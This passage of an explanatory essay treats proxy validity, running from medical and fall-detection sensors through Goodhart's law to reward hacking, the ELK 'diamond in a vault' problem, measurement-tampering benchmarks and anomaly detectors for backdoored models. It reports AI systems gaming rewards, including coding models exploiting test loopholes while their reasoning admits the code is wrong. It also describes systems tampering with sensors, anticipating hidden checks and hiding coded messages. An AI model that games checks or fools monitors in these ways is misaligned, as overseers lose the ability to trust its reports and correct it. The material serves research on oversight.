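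The draft also limits how much bias may vary with skin tone. Martin and colleagues point out that the limit would allow a variation of 1.5 points, the top of the range they observed, so a device could pass and still miss low oxygen far more often in patients with dark skin. The guidance is not yet final. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed work on pulse oximeters only as "under construction". *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency made finishing the guidance a second-tier priority for the 2027 fiscal year.

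### Staged falls and real falls

Some older people wear a device that calls for help if they fall. Its software checks accelerometer readings for patterns such as a sudden impact followed by lying still. Developers have usually tested these detectors on healthy volunteers who fall on purpose.

*Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (Bagalà, Becker and colleagues, 2012) tested 13 published detection methods on recordings of 29 real falls. On average, the methods detected 57 per cent of the falls. One of them had detected all 240 falls staged by ten young volunteers in its developers' own test, with no errors on other activities. The methods produced between 3 and 85 false alarms in a day of monitoring three patients.

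Volunteers who simulate falls know that they are about to fall, and they land on something soft. Real falls vary more. In the full set of 32 recordings, four people hit a wall or locker on the way down and four landed on a bed or sofa. The accelerometer may have recorded all of these movements correctly, but the relation between falling and acceleration changed, so a more precise accelerometer wouldn't solve the problem. The oximeters, by contrast, measured blood oxygen inaccurately.

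Bagalà and colleagues calculated the methods' average specificity, 83 per cent, from the 1,170 of their 10,050 one-minute periods in which the wearer was active. In the other periods the wearer was resting, and no method raised a false alarm. Including those periods would have raised the average to about 98 per cent without any change to the detectors. A detector's accuracy figure can therefore differ between two care homes just because the residents of one spend more time in bed.

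The 29 falls came from only a few people, most of whom had a rare brain disease that causes frequent falls, so the 57 per cent may not apply to other older people. A larger sample would be hard to collect, since Bagalà and colleagues estimate that capturing 100 real falls would take about 100,000 days of recording. Broadley, Klenk and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology*, also conclude that detectors developed on staged falls perform poorly on real ones, but staged tests remain common. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*, a recent review, describes wearable detectors with 95 to 100 per cent accuracy on simulated falls, but most of the wearable systems it covers had been tested on healthy volunteers, not people with dementia.

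### Pedestrians

For an automated car, the true state might be that a person is standing in the road 30 metres ahead. Invariance requires the car's camera system to be equally likely to detect that person regardless of their age, their skin tone, and whether it is day or night.

The mix of day and night photographs in a test can create or hide a difference in miss rates between skin tones. In one invented example, a detector misses 5 per cent of people by day and 15 per cent at night, regardless of skin tone. If a tenth of the test photographs of light-skinned people were taken at night, but half of those of dark-skinned people were, the overall miss rates are 6 and 10 per cent. The gap comes entirely from the lighting. In a second invented example, the detector misses 5 per cent of everybody by day, but at night it misses 10 per cent of light-skinned people and 20 per cent of dark-skinned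 people. If only one photograph in twenty of each group was taken at night, the overall rates are 5.25 and 5.75 per cent, which almost hides the serious difference at night. Testers need to compare skin tones separately for day and night.

When a detector is compared across ages, the true state in the definition should be the one that the safety requirement is about, even if another variable explains the difference in miss rates. The car needs to stop before it reaches a pedestrian, so the comparison should hold distance fixed rather than image size. A child 1.1 metres tall at 20 metres looks as tall in the image as an adult of 1.65 metres at 30 metres, and a detector might be equally likely to miss them both. It would then treat children and adults alike at a given image size, but it would be more likely to miss a child than an adult at the same distance.

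### Why every test needs a reference

Psychologists usually test invariance in stages. They add a starting level, τ, to the formula for a reflective indicator:

reading = τ + λ × (true state) + error

*Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* describes the usual sequence of tests. *Configural* invariance means that the same items measure the same attributes in every group. *Metric* invariance adds that λ, the strength of the response, is equal across groups, and *scalar* invariance adds that τ is equal too. Researchers add these restrictions to a model one at a time and check whether each makes it fit the data noticeably worse.

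The distinction is useful for sensors because an error in λ can go unnoticed in ordinary conditions. Suppose an oximeter is exactly right on light skin, but on dark skin its reading is 24 + 0.75 × the true saturation. At a true saturation of 96 per cent it is right for both groups, but at 88 per cent it reads 90 on dark skin. Checking only healthy people at rest would miss the fault, which is why laboratory tests lower the volunteers' oxygen.

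Psychologists can't observe the true state, which limits what any test of invariance can show. If every item on an anxiety questionnaire gives lower scores in one group, the people in that group may be less anxious, or all the items may be biased in the same direction. Lowering each item's τ by its λ × c changes the group's average scores exactly as lowering everyone's anxiety by c would. Researchers therefore assume that at least some items, called *anchors*, work the same way in both groups. The data can show that items give inconsistent estimates of a group's anxiety, but not that all the items are unbiased.

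This part of psychometrics carries over easily to sensors, and may even work better there, because engineers can often set or measure the true state. They can hang a known weight from a robot's wrist or put a dummy at a measured distance from a car, whereas nobody can give two people the same amount of anxiety. For the warehouse alarm, the company could stage the same approaches with a dummy by day and by night. If the alarm responds equally often day and night, the extra alarms on the night shift probably reflect real danger.

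The reference used to check a sensor must also mean the same thing across people and conditions. A company that checks its camera against workers' incident reports will get the wrong answer if night workers are less likely to report incidents. The review of dementia technology describes a study of long-term care in which incident reports and video agreed on the cause of the imbalance in only 45.5 per cent of falls. Either source may be good enough to establish that somebody fell, but testing whether a detector works equally well for slips and faints would need a better reference.

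### Updates, wear and new sites

X in the definition can also be a date, a software version or a building. Psychologists already compare dates this way. *A life-course and time perspective on the construct validity of psychological distress* examines whether a questionnaire works the same way across rounds of a survey, as well as for women and men.

A worn force gauge may register only 90 per cent of the true force. A robot that stops when the gauge registers 140 newtons would then press with about 156 newtons before stopping. The recorded forces would also fall by a tenth, so the robot would seem gentler. More readings from the same gauge can't correct this impression, but a weekly check with a known weight would.

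A software update can change the proxy while the sensor stays the same. Engineers can run stored recordings with known outcomes through the old and new versions and compare the results separately for each group and condition. They don't have to repeat every test after every change. The FDA draft suggests that a new clinical study may be unnecessary if a modification doesn't change an oximeter's optics, signal processing or saturation algorithm. That rule is sensible for a device whose parts have separate functions, but it is harder to apply to a neural network, where retraining to recognise forklifts might also change how well the network recognises people.

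Stored recordings don't help with a new site because they were made at the old ones. A new warehouse may have shiny floors that cause errors in a range sensor's readings, or workers who wear reflective jackets. The company has to repeat at least some of the staged tests there before relying on the earlier results.

### Conditions nobody has sampled

Tests of invariance cover only the conditions in the data. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in a Commercial Smartphone and Smartwatch Device* followed the official procedure, with healthy volunteers whose saturation ranged from about 70 to 100 per cent. It acknowledges that the results give no information about patients with lower saturations or poor blood flow to the hands. Many of the patients who most need an oximeter are in one of those groups.

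Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as day or night and wet or dry, have 1,024 combinations. By the rule of three, showing that a detector misses fewer than 1 per cent of people in one combination takes about 300 trials without a miss, so all 1,024 would take about 307,000. Engineers can run fewer tests if they assume that the conditions don't interact, but that assumption can fail. In the second pedestrian example, skin tone made a difference only at night.

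Knowing the mechanism allows some extrapolation. Someone who knows that pigment weakens an oximeter's response to red light can predict that the error will grow as oxygen falls, and check this at a few points. But the engineers who tested a 767's thrust reverser in slow flight also had a theory of how the aeroplane would behave, and it didn't hold in a fast climb.

A company can also make the robot stop whenever conditions leave the range the company has tested. This works if another sensor can detect the change, as a light meter can detect darkness. If someone wears a jacket made of an untested fabric that the camera can't distinguish from the floor, the robot may have no reading that would trigger a stop.

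## What happens to a valid proxy when a system is optimised for it

Training a system on a proxy favours whatever actions raise the reading, so it tends to lead the system into conditions that nobody has sampled. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly training, search or selection favours those actions. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when people start using them to control something, which is now called Goodhart's law. A correlation describes the actions that were common when someone measured it, and it may not hold for the actions that optimisation pressure favours.

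### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. The *regressional* form arises because readings include some error, so selecting the best reading also selects for error in its favour. If a company tests 200 robot arms and buys the one with the lowest recorded contact force, the true force is probably a little higher than recorded. Every inexact measure has this problem, but the harm is limited because the chosen arm is still likely to be gentler than most. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this form as the easiest to beat, because Bayes' theorem can be used to calculate how much to discount a good reading.

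In the *extremal* form, selection leads into a region where the earlier relation between proxy and target no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, so its highest readings poorly predict the damage the wind will do. The change can be abrupt, which makes it harder to anticipate than ordinary error.

The *causal* form occurs when acting on a measure changes how it relates to the property it stands for. If a planner uses accurate wind readings to decide where to put windmills and builds many in one place, the windmills slow the wind and the earlier readings no longer apply. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a language-model example in which informative answers tend to be both long and good, but selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better.

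The *adversarial* form involves another agent with different goals. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats a well-known example of a cleaning robot that gets a reward for seeing no mess, and so closes its cameras.

Any of these mechanisms could make a reading rise while the outcome stays flat. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) therefore requires evidence of the mechanism before anyone applies one of the four labels. The label matters because the remedies differ. For example, a discount corrects for lucky errors but not for closed cameras.

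### A sensor that one action in 10,000 blinds

An illustration with invented numbers shows how little a correlation can reveal. Suppose that the true safety of an action is standard normal (a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), and that the reading adds independent normal error with a variance of 0.235. The two then correlate at .9, and the expected true safety at a reading of m is

0.9² × m = 0.81m

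At a reading of 4 it is 3.24. That is only the regressional form, and higher readings still mean safer actions.

If one action in 10,000 blinds the sensor, making it return 6 regardless of the true value, the correlation across all actions falls only from .900 to .899. But only about one ordinary action in 30 million produces a reading above 6, so a blinding action, if one is available, nearly always has the highest reading. The table shows the average result when a system picks the action with the highest reading from a random set.

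| Actions to choose from | Chance that the pick blinds the sensor | Average reading | Average true safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| 100,000 | 99.7% | 6.0 | 0.0 |

Choosing from more actions improves true safety up to about a thousand actions and then reduces it, although the sensor reading rises throughout. With 100,000 actions, the chosen action is on average no safer than one picked at random, whereas the formula predicts a true safety of 4.86. The system doesn't need to intend this or have any notion that it has a sensor.

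Validation by random sampling would probably miss the problem. A study of 1,000 random actions has about a one in ten chance of including an action that blinds the sensor, and even if it did, that one point would lower the correlation only to about .89. If investigators checked the ten highest readings out of 100,000, most of them would come from a blinded sensor. So they need to check both a random sample and the actions that optimisation selects.

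### What the theory assumes and proves

Developers of language models often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. They train a *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. To limit the damage from errors in the reward model, they usually subtract a penalty for behaving differently from the original language model. The usual measure of that difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

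D = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

where Q(x) is the probability of output x before this training and P(x) is its probability afterwards.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this penalty can fail completely. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is error. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any decaying exponential. If X is heavy-tailed and V isn't, some models have arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small divergence, while their true value is about what it was before training.

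Such a model very occasionally produces enormous errors. Suppose errors above t originally occur with probability 1/t³. A model that produces an error above 1,000 in one output in 100 adds at least 10 to its average reward, at a divergence of about 0.15. If it instead produces an error above a million in one output in 100,000, it also adds at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.0003.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reports that if the measure's error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores.

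Light-tailed errors are less dangerous. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error X and the true value V are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises V without limit. They tested two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed.

For sensors, independence is the assumption to worry about. A force gauge has a maximum reading, so its errors can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The blinded sensor's error was never large either, but it depended on which action the system took. Kwa and colleagues give another example in which dependence ruins a proxy. The error is zero except for actions with a true value between −1 and 1, where it is normal with a mean of zero and a large spread. The proxy is then right on average at every true value, yet nearly all of its highest readings come from those middling actions. However high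 the reading, the average true value approaches only 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the actions with the highest readings cluster at the top of that band.)

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that some *base policy* produces. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the base policy might be ordinary human driving. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. In one traffic simulation, higher average speed goes with shorter journey times when cars drive typically. Automated cars trained to raise average speed block a slip road, so that motorway traffic flows freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely.

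Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the true improvement:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², also measures how differently the new policy behaves, but it penalises rare actions much more heavily than KL divergence does. The theorem assumes that the new policy takes only actions that the base policy sometimes takes.

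We can apply this to the blinded sensor, with random choice as the base policy. If the system picks at random from the tenth of actions with the highest readings, χ² is 9 and the theorem guarantees a gain of about 0.49 standard deviations, which is conservative because the real gain is about 1.6. If it picks from the top hundredth, χ² is 99 and the lower limit is negative, so there is no guarantee, although the real gain is even larger. For a system that always blinds the sensor, which is the case that matters, the lower limit is about −43, so the theorem correctly gives no assurance.

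Laidlaw and colleagues tried such penalties in five simulations. In one, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears to be watered. The base policy had a true reward of 5.86. Optimising the proxy reduced this to 2.35 without a penalty and raised it to 9.17 with the best χ² penalty. However, the results with penalties are for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and developers who can't observe the true reward would have to choose the strength some other way.

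*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems by Skalse and colleagues about whether a proxy can be unhackable. When the set of possible policies is rich enough, the only useful proxy that never favours a worse policy is one that ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. When the system can choose only from a finite list of policies, other unhackable proxies generally exist. This is a reason to limit what a system can do as well as to improve its sensors.

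### Training runs with a hidden second measure

Researchers can watch a proxy fail if they train on one measure and keep a better one out of the training. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a coding model on programming problems and rewarded it for passing tests with three known loopholes. One loophole let a program pass by returning an object that counts as equal to any correct answer. A complete set of tests, which didn't affect the reward, measured whether the programs worked.

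During training, the pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86 per cent, while the pass rate on the complete tests rose to 49 per cent at around step 100 and then fell to 12 per cent. Anyone who validated the flawed tests at step 100 would have found that training on them was improving the programs.

The model's stated reasoning also changed. The share of its discussions of loophole-exploiting programs that acknowledged the programs were wrong rose from 11 per cent at step 40 to 74 per cent at step 200. In one case, the reasoning said that the program didn't solve the problem but would pass the tests. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had left out the adversarial form in 2022 because its models weren't capable enough, and warned against extrapolating its results to models that were.

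Other proxies never work under training, or fail only for some models. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a reward for surface features of legal writing, such as citations and legal jargon, rose from −0.5 to 1.7 during training while the true reward stayed close to zero. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested eight models, and only two learned to exploit the flawed reward. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 examples, of which 1.2 per cent showed reward hacking, and all of them went on to learn it within 100 steps of training. A proxy that works for one model can therefore fail for another whose training differed only slightly.

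The better measure in such experiments is often itself a proxy. Many studies of reward models use a larger reward model as the "true" reward. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train on their "true" reward because they found that it could also be hacked with enough optimisation.

### Teaching to the test and selecting on a score

Psychologists and educators encountered this problem long before language models existed. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits the psychologist Donald Campbell, co-inventor of the multitrait-multimethod matrix, with noticing it before Goodhart did. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more they will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor.

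Manheim and Garrabrant consider a familiar case of teaching to the test, in which a teacher drills pupils in general exam technique. Scores on two tests may both rise, but they will probably correlate less than before, because differences in technique were part of why the same pupils did well on both. If the teacher instead changes the marks, they stop measuring learning at all. But scores can also rise under pressure because coaching has produced the real improvement that Gulliksen described.

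An employer who hires only applicants with high test scores will find that scores predict performance less well among those hired than among all applicants. This is called *range restriction*. The people hired have similar scores, so random error accounts for more of the differences between them, even though the test is no worse than before. In the sensor example without any blinding actions, the correlation falls from .9 to .54 among the top hundredth of readings. Psychologists can work backwards from the .54 to the .9 if they assume that the relation is a straight line with the same spread everywhere.

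Investigators can compare their results with the correlation expected from range restriction alone, which is .54 among the top hundredth of readings. If one action in 10,000 blinds the sensor, the correlation in that group is only about .1, and among the top thousandth it is about −.7. An investigator who expected .54 and found .1 would know that something else was wrong, but one who applied the standard correction without checking its assumptions would attribute the whole drop to range restriction.

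Psychologists have known for decades that using a score can make it less valid, but their methods suit fairly weak optimisation pressure. A pupil sits an exam a few times and doesn't get a mark after each answer, and examiners can write new questions every year. Beigi and colleagues scored their model on each program it wrote over about 200 training steps, using tests whose loopholes stayed the same. Range restriction also assumes a fixed pool of candidates, whereas training can produce kinds of action that didn't exist when researchers measured the correlation.

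Classical test theory has no term for how strongly a system has been optimised for its score, but KL or χ² divergence from the base policy can serve as one. A developer could then report that a proxy correlates at .9 with safety under the base policy, and that investigators have checked it up to a stated divergence. This would extend the idea that validity belongs to a particular use of a test rather than to the test itself, much as Prentice defined a surrogate outcome relative to the treatments being compared.

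### Limited optimisation and repeated checks

Developers might reply that they can keep a proxy usable by stopping optimisation in time and rechecking the proxy during training. Theory supports the first part, stopping in time. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* finds that in many simulated tasks, true performance often falls only after optimisation passes a critical point. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study systems that pursue a fixed objective about outcomes. Under their conditions, a capable enough system does catastrophic damage, while random or simple behaviour is safe. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount gives valuable results.

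Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how far to go. Their model treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. If the reward model has learned from M comparisons between answers, and K is the largest KL divergence that developers allow, the true gain is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

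where p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Developers should therefore let K grow roughly in line with log(pM). Beyond that, more optimisation can't help and may do harm. More data helps slowly. In the accompanying experiments, the best true gain closely followed √(log M), which rises by only 40 per cent when M goes from 600 to 300,000.

Repeatedly updating the proxy also helps. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds in which they collected new preferences about the current model's answers, retrained the reward model and trained the language model again. The gap between proxy and true reward tended to shrink, especially when they kept the data from earlier rounds. But most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The experiments used small models,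 with a larger reward model in place of human judges.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, correct a flawed proxy instead of replacing it. They use simulated human preferences between the trained system's behaviour and a reference policy's, mainly to lower the reward where the proxy set it too high. This worked well in several simulations, including the tomato and traffic ones. In a simulation of insulin treatment, though, longer training on the repaired reward eventually made patients' outcomes worse.

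Repeated checks have to deal with exploitation that can shift or return after a fix, as Beigi and colleagues found. When they closed two of the three loopholes, the model moved to the third. Switching to the complete tests cut the share of programs that exploited a loophole from 40 to 3 per cent. But after they restored the flawed tests, the share was back to 25 per cent within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

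Checks can also lose their value. Suppose a check passes every safe version of a system and one in ten unsafe versions. If half of all versions are unsafe, about 9 per cent of those that pass are unsafe. If training has made 99 per cent of versions unsafe, that figure rises to about 91 per cent, although the check is as accurate as before. If developers adjust the training until a version passes, they are optimising for the check. They need some evidence that never influences the training, such as staged tests that a separate team designs from scratch each time.

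The timing of checks matters too. Beigi and colleagues found that some versions of their model exploited loopholes in fewer than 5 per cent of programs but could readily explain, when asked, how a wrong program would pass the tests. Twenty training steps later, their average rate was 37 per cent. A company that checked only behaviour, and only every fifty steps, could have approved one of these versions shortly before it became unsafe.

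## When the system can alter what its sensors report

Frequent checks help only if they still measure what they are supposed to. A system that can cover a camera or rewrite a test may pass every check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, made this problem well known with a story about a vault.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery too complicated for its owner to operate. One part of the system, the *predictor*, takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to such videos.

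This works as long as people can understand the actions. But a more complicated plan might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there. The predicted video would look just as good, so the search would not rank the plan lower. A strong search can find such plans even if they are rare, as in the earlier example of a blinded sensor.

But the predictor must somehow use information about the interference to predict the video correctly. Christiano and colleagues call such information *latent knowledge*. They consider training an extra component, the *reporter*, to answer questions using this knowledge, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People would train the reporter on simple cases where they were sure of the answer, and hope that it also answered truthfully in cases they couldn't follow.

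Two very different reporters could come out of this training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal account of events into an answer. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions, and gives that as its answer. The argument runs as follows:

1. The training labels record what people conclude from what they can see.
2. In the labelled cases, those conclusions are true.
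3. The direct translator and the human simulator therefore give the same answers in every labelled case, and fit the labels equally well.
4. So the labels alone cannot select the direct translator.

This doesn't show that training would produce a human simulator, and Christiano and colleagues think it isn't obvious which reporter would emerge. Mistakes in the labels would favor the human simulator, though. If people mislabel one case in 100 because the footage misleads them, the direct translator disagrees with that label, while the human simulator matches all 100. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* also points out that many ways of reasoning besides these two would fit the training answers.

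The training data lack what psychologists call discriminant evidence. "The diamond is there" and "an observer would think the diamond is there" are different constructs, but they correlate perfectly in the labelled cases. Separating them requires cases where they differ and someone knows whether the diamond is there.

### Ways to resist the argument

Engineers can create some of those cases. They could remove the diamond, tape a photograph of it over the lens, and label the case "gone" because they took it themselves. A reporter that judged only by the footage would get this case wrong. That weakens the first premise, since the label no longer comes from what an observer sees. But a reporter could still match every label by working out what someone with the engineers' notes would believe. The engineers can also stage only the kinds of tampering they can think of and carry out.

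A different reply accepts that the two reporters fit equally well but denies that fit is all that matters. Training methods favour some solutions over others, so developers could try to make the direct translator the easier one to learn. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest in which ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. Many of them tried to do this, and ARC found a counterexample to each main family:

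- **Reward smooth answers.** If a thief raises a screen in front of the camera slightly faster each time, a human simulator's answer changes abruptly once the screen is too fast to see. The direct translator's answer should hardly change. But the predictor may store its account of the world in a form where a tiny change, such as adding the word "not", reverses the meaning.
- **Penalise use of too much of the predictor.** A human simulator needs the predicted observations, whereas a direct translator needs the events behind them. In some cases, though, it takes less information to determine what a person will believe than what is true.
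- **Reward answers that help another AI system.** True answers should be useful for other tasks, but a reporter could also help by hiding coded information in answers that people can't check.

These counterexamples show that a method can fail, but not how often it fails in practice. ARC wants a method that works even in the worst case, a much higher standard than engineers apply to most sensors. A company choosing a monitor for a warehouse robot would also want to know each method's failure rate.

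The assumption that the predictor has the relevant knowledge also needs testing. If a screen showing a recorded picture covers the lens, a predictor can forecast the video without working out where the diamond has gone. It needs to represent the screen in some way, but not the thief's escape route. Asking whether anything has interfered with the camera is therefore safer than asking where the diamond is.

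### Hidden sensors

The owner could install a second camera and keep its footage out of the data used to train the system. People could then use the footage either to label cases for the reporter or only to check the finished system.

If labels come from a hidden second camera, the reporter may learn to match them by predicting the readings of every sensor, including that camera, and then answering as a person with all of those readings would. A capable system might detect the camera or guess from its owner's past behaviour that it exists. It wouldn't need to be certain, since it could allow for any sensor that might exist.

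Supporters can reply that the owner controls the training data. If all of the data come from before the camera was installed, the system has no direct evidence of that camera. This is a good reply for simple systems, but it is less convincing for a system that knows people often install hidden cameras.

Using the second camera only as a check is more promising. It resembles a criterion in a validation study, and one clear failure would be enough to reject the system. Like any check, it loses value each time developers use its footage to adjust the system. The two cameras also must not share a cause of failure, but a convincing fake diamond would fool both.

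Christiano and colleagues support installing many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them. They think it would be dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it. This danger is a reason to work on other methods too, but it doesn't make the extra camera less useful today.

### Feedback on an action that nobody took

Developers can also change how the system receives feedback. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system gets feedback on the action it takes, so an action that corrupts the feedback can raise its own score. *Decoupled feedback* separates the action taken from the action evaluated.

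In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Tom Everitt and colleagues studied a version of this problem in which a system can learn about the value of a situation from other situations. If more than 2q sources report on each situation and at most q of them are corrupt, the uncorrupted sources are always in the majority. This result requires a known limit on the number of corrupt sources, and a system that could corrupt all of them would exceed that limit.

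In a later version, called *decoupled approval*, the system takes an action a, but people give feedback on a different action b. The system picks both independently from the same policy π. Suppose the feedback is V(b) + C(a), where V(b) is what people really think of b and C(a) is the distortion that a causes. The average learning update is then

E[(V(b) + C(a)) ∇log π(b)] = E[V(b) ∇log π(b)]

The distortion drops out because a and b are independent and ∇log π(b), the direction that makes b more likely, averages zero.

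For example, suppose a robot can either work carefully, which is really worth 1, or cover the camera, which is worth 0 but adds 5 to any feedback. Ordinary feedback gives careful work 1 and covering the camera 5, so the robot learns to cover it. If the robot instead receives decoupled feedback while choosing each action half the time, the distortion averages 2.5 whichever action people are judging. Careful work then gets 3.5 on average and covering the camera gets 2.5, so the robot learns to work carefully.

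DeepMind researchers tested this in 2020 in REALab, a simulated world where feedback passes through objects the system can move. Systems trained with ordinary learning methods tampered with the feedback, while those trained with decoupled approval largely avoided doing so.

The method assumes that the distortion doesn't depend on b. If tampering made people approve of tampering in particular, the distortion would no longer cancel out. The method also requires that people can judge b without seeing its results. This is easy when b is covering a camera, but the difficult plans in the vault are the ones whose effects people can't foresee.

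### The 2023 benchmarks

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) turned the vault problem into experiments in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. Each example in their data has several yes-or-no measurements and a true outcome. In the *trusted set*, every measurement matches the truth. In the *untrusted set*, some measurements don't, and the detector's designers can't use the true outcomes for training. An example whose measurements are all good is a *real positive* if the outcome occurred and a *fake positive* if it didn't.

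The detector has to separate real positives from fake ones. Roger and colleagues score it by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen real positive a higher score than a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They compare each technique with simple baselines and with a ceiling, the score of a detector trained on the true outcomes.

| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | Detection |
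|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A "diamond" is still in a list after a short program runs | The list's highest shine and hardness, and its printed contents | Four techniques beat the baselines |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story really makes its profit target | GPT-4's predictions of what three audit checks would find | Three beat the baselines |
| Text properties | A text meets a given condition | Three features that a rewritten text should then have | Two beat the baselines |
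| Function correctness | A program is correct | Results of 5 to 10 tests | None clearly beat the baselines |

Roger and colleagues describe the diamond results inconsistently, writing in one place that four techniques came close to the ceiling and in another that none did. Their accounts of the story results also differ, but in the detailed results the best technique fell well short of a nearly perfect ceiling.

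One of the more successful techniques is to look for traces of failed tampering. If two measurements show that the diamond is safe and a third shows that it has gone, something has probably interfered with at least one of them. The researchers train a detector to distinguish these inconsistent cases from trusted ones, then apply it to cases in which all the measurements agree. The technique depends on successful tampering resembling failed tampering. The text and programming datasets contain no failed attempts that leave strong evidence, which may be why results on them were worse. The models were also worse at predicting the measurements there, so they may not have represented the events well enough for any detector to work.

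The researchers wrote the tampering into the data, and no system was learning to evade the detectors. The benchmarks therefore test whether a detector can recognise tampering by a system that isn't trying to evade detection. Roger and colleagues expect their simple techniques to fail seriously in some important cases.

### Evidence from inside the model

These detectors use a model's *activations*, the numbers that pass between the parts of a neural network as it processes an input. Psychologists would call this *response-process evidence*, which belongs to Messick's substantive aspect of validity. A pupil may get a sum right by guessing or copying, and an examiner can often tell by looking at the working. AI researchers have more complete records than the examiner, since they can save every activation, but they are much less sure what the records mean.

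*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), applies the idea to the vault. Normally the diamond appears on camera because light is reflecting from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief installs a fake, the picture stays the same for a different reason. ARC proposes explaining, in terms of the model's internals, why the model predicts a safe diamond in trusted cases, then testing whether that explanation still applies in a new case. This differs from looking for unusual inputs, because the model may process an unusual scene in the normal way.

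Borsboom would probably approve of the proposal, since it tests whether the attribute causes the reading, not just whether the two are correlated. But ARC has no adequate definition of an explanation, and thinks there is a good chance that finding the explanations will be impossible.

Simpler methods have done well on easier problems. EleutherAI, a research group, trained models to answer accurately when a prompt began with one name and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with another. An anomaly detector distinguished the two kinds of behaviour with an average AUROC of 0.95. Anthropic's detectors scored above 0.99 on models it had trained to misbehave after a hidden trigger. It built them from general pairs of statements, such as "yes" and "no" in reply to a question about doing something dangerous, without information about the trigger.

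Neither result concerns measurement tampering, so they don't show how much detectors have improved on the 2023 datasets. The researchers had also trained these models to have distinct modes of behaviour, which may have made the difference unusually easy to find.

A high AUROC can also make a detector seem better than it is. Suppose detector scores follow bell curves with the same spread for honest and tampered cases. With a threshold that flags 1 per cent of honest cases, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches only half of the tampered ones, and a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 catches about 83 per cent.

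Reading an agent's log seems to be harder. 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, reports on a test by researchers at Meta in which AI models have to find the exact commands an agent used to cheat. The test uses 169 records of agents doing research, with an average of 264 commands each. A typical record contains only one such command. The best model, Claude Opus 5, had an F1 score of 64.9 out of 100. F1 combines the share of cheating commands that a model finds with the share of the commands it flags that are cheats. Most of the other models scored below 53.

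When an agent edits its log, that doesn't also edit the record of its activations, which is an advantage of using activations as evidence. But if developers train a system until a detector that reads its activations stops flagging tampering, the system may have stopped tampering, or it may now represent tampering in a way the detector misses. Developers should therefore keep the detector's output out of training too.

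### Faking on personality tests

Psychologists have long dealt with dishonest answers. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire used to assess mental health, includes *validity scales* meant to reveal how someone approached the test. Its Lie scale contains statements about small faults that almost everybody has. A person who denies them all is probably trying to look good. Other scales count answers that even people with serious mental illness rarely give. A high score on these scales suggests that someone is exaggerating or answering carelessly.

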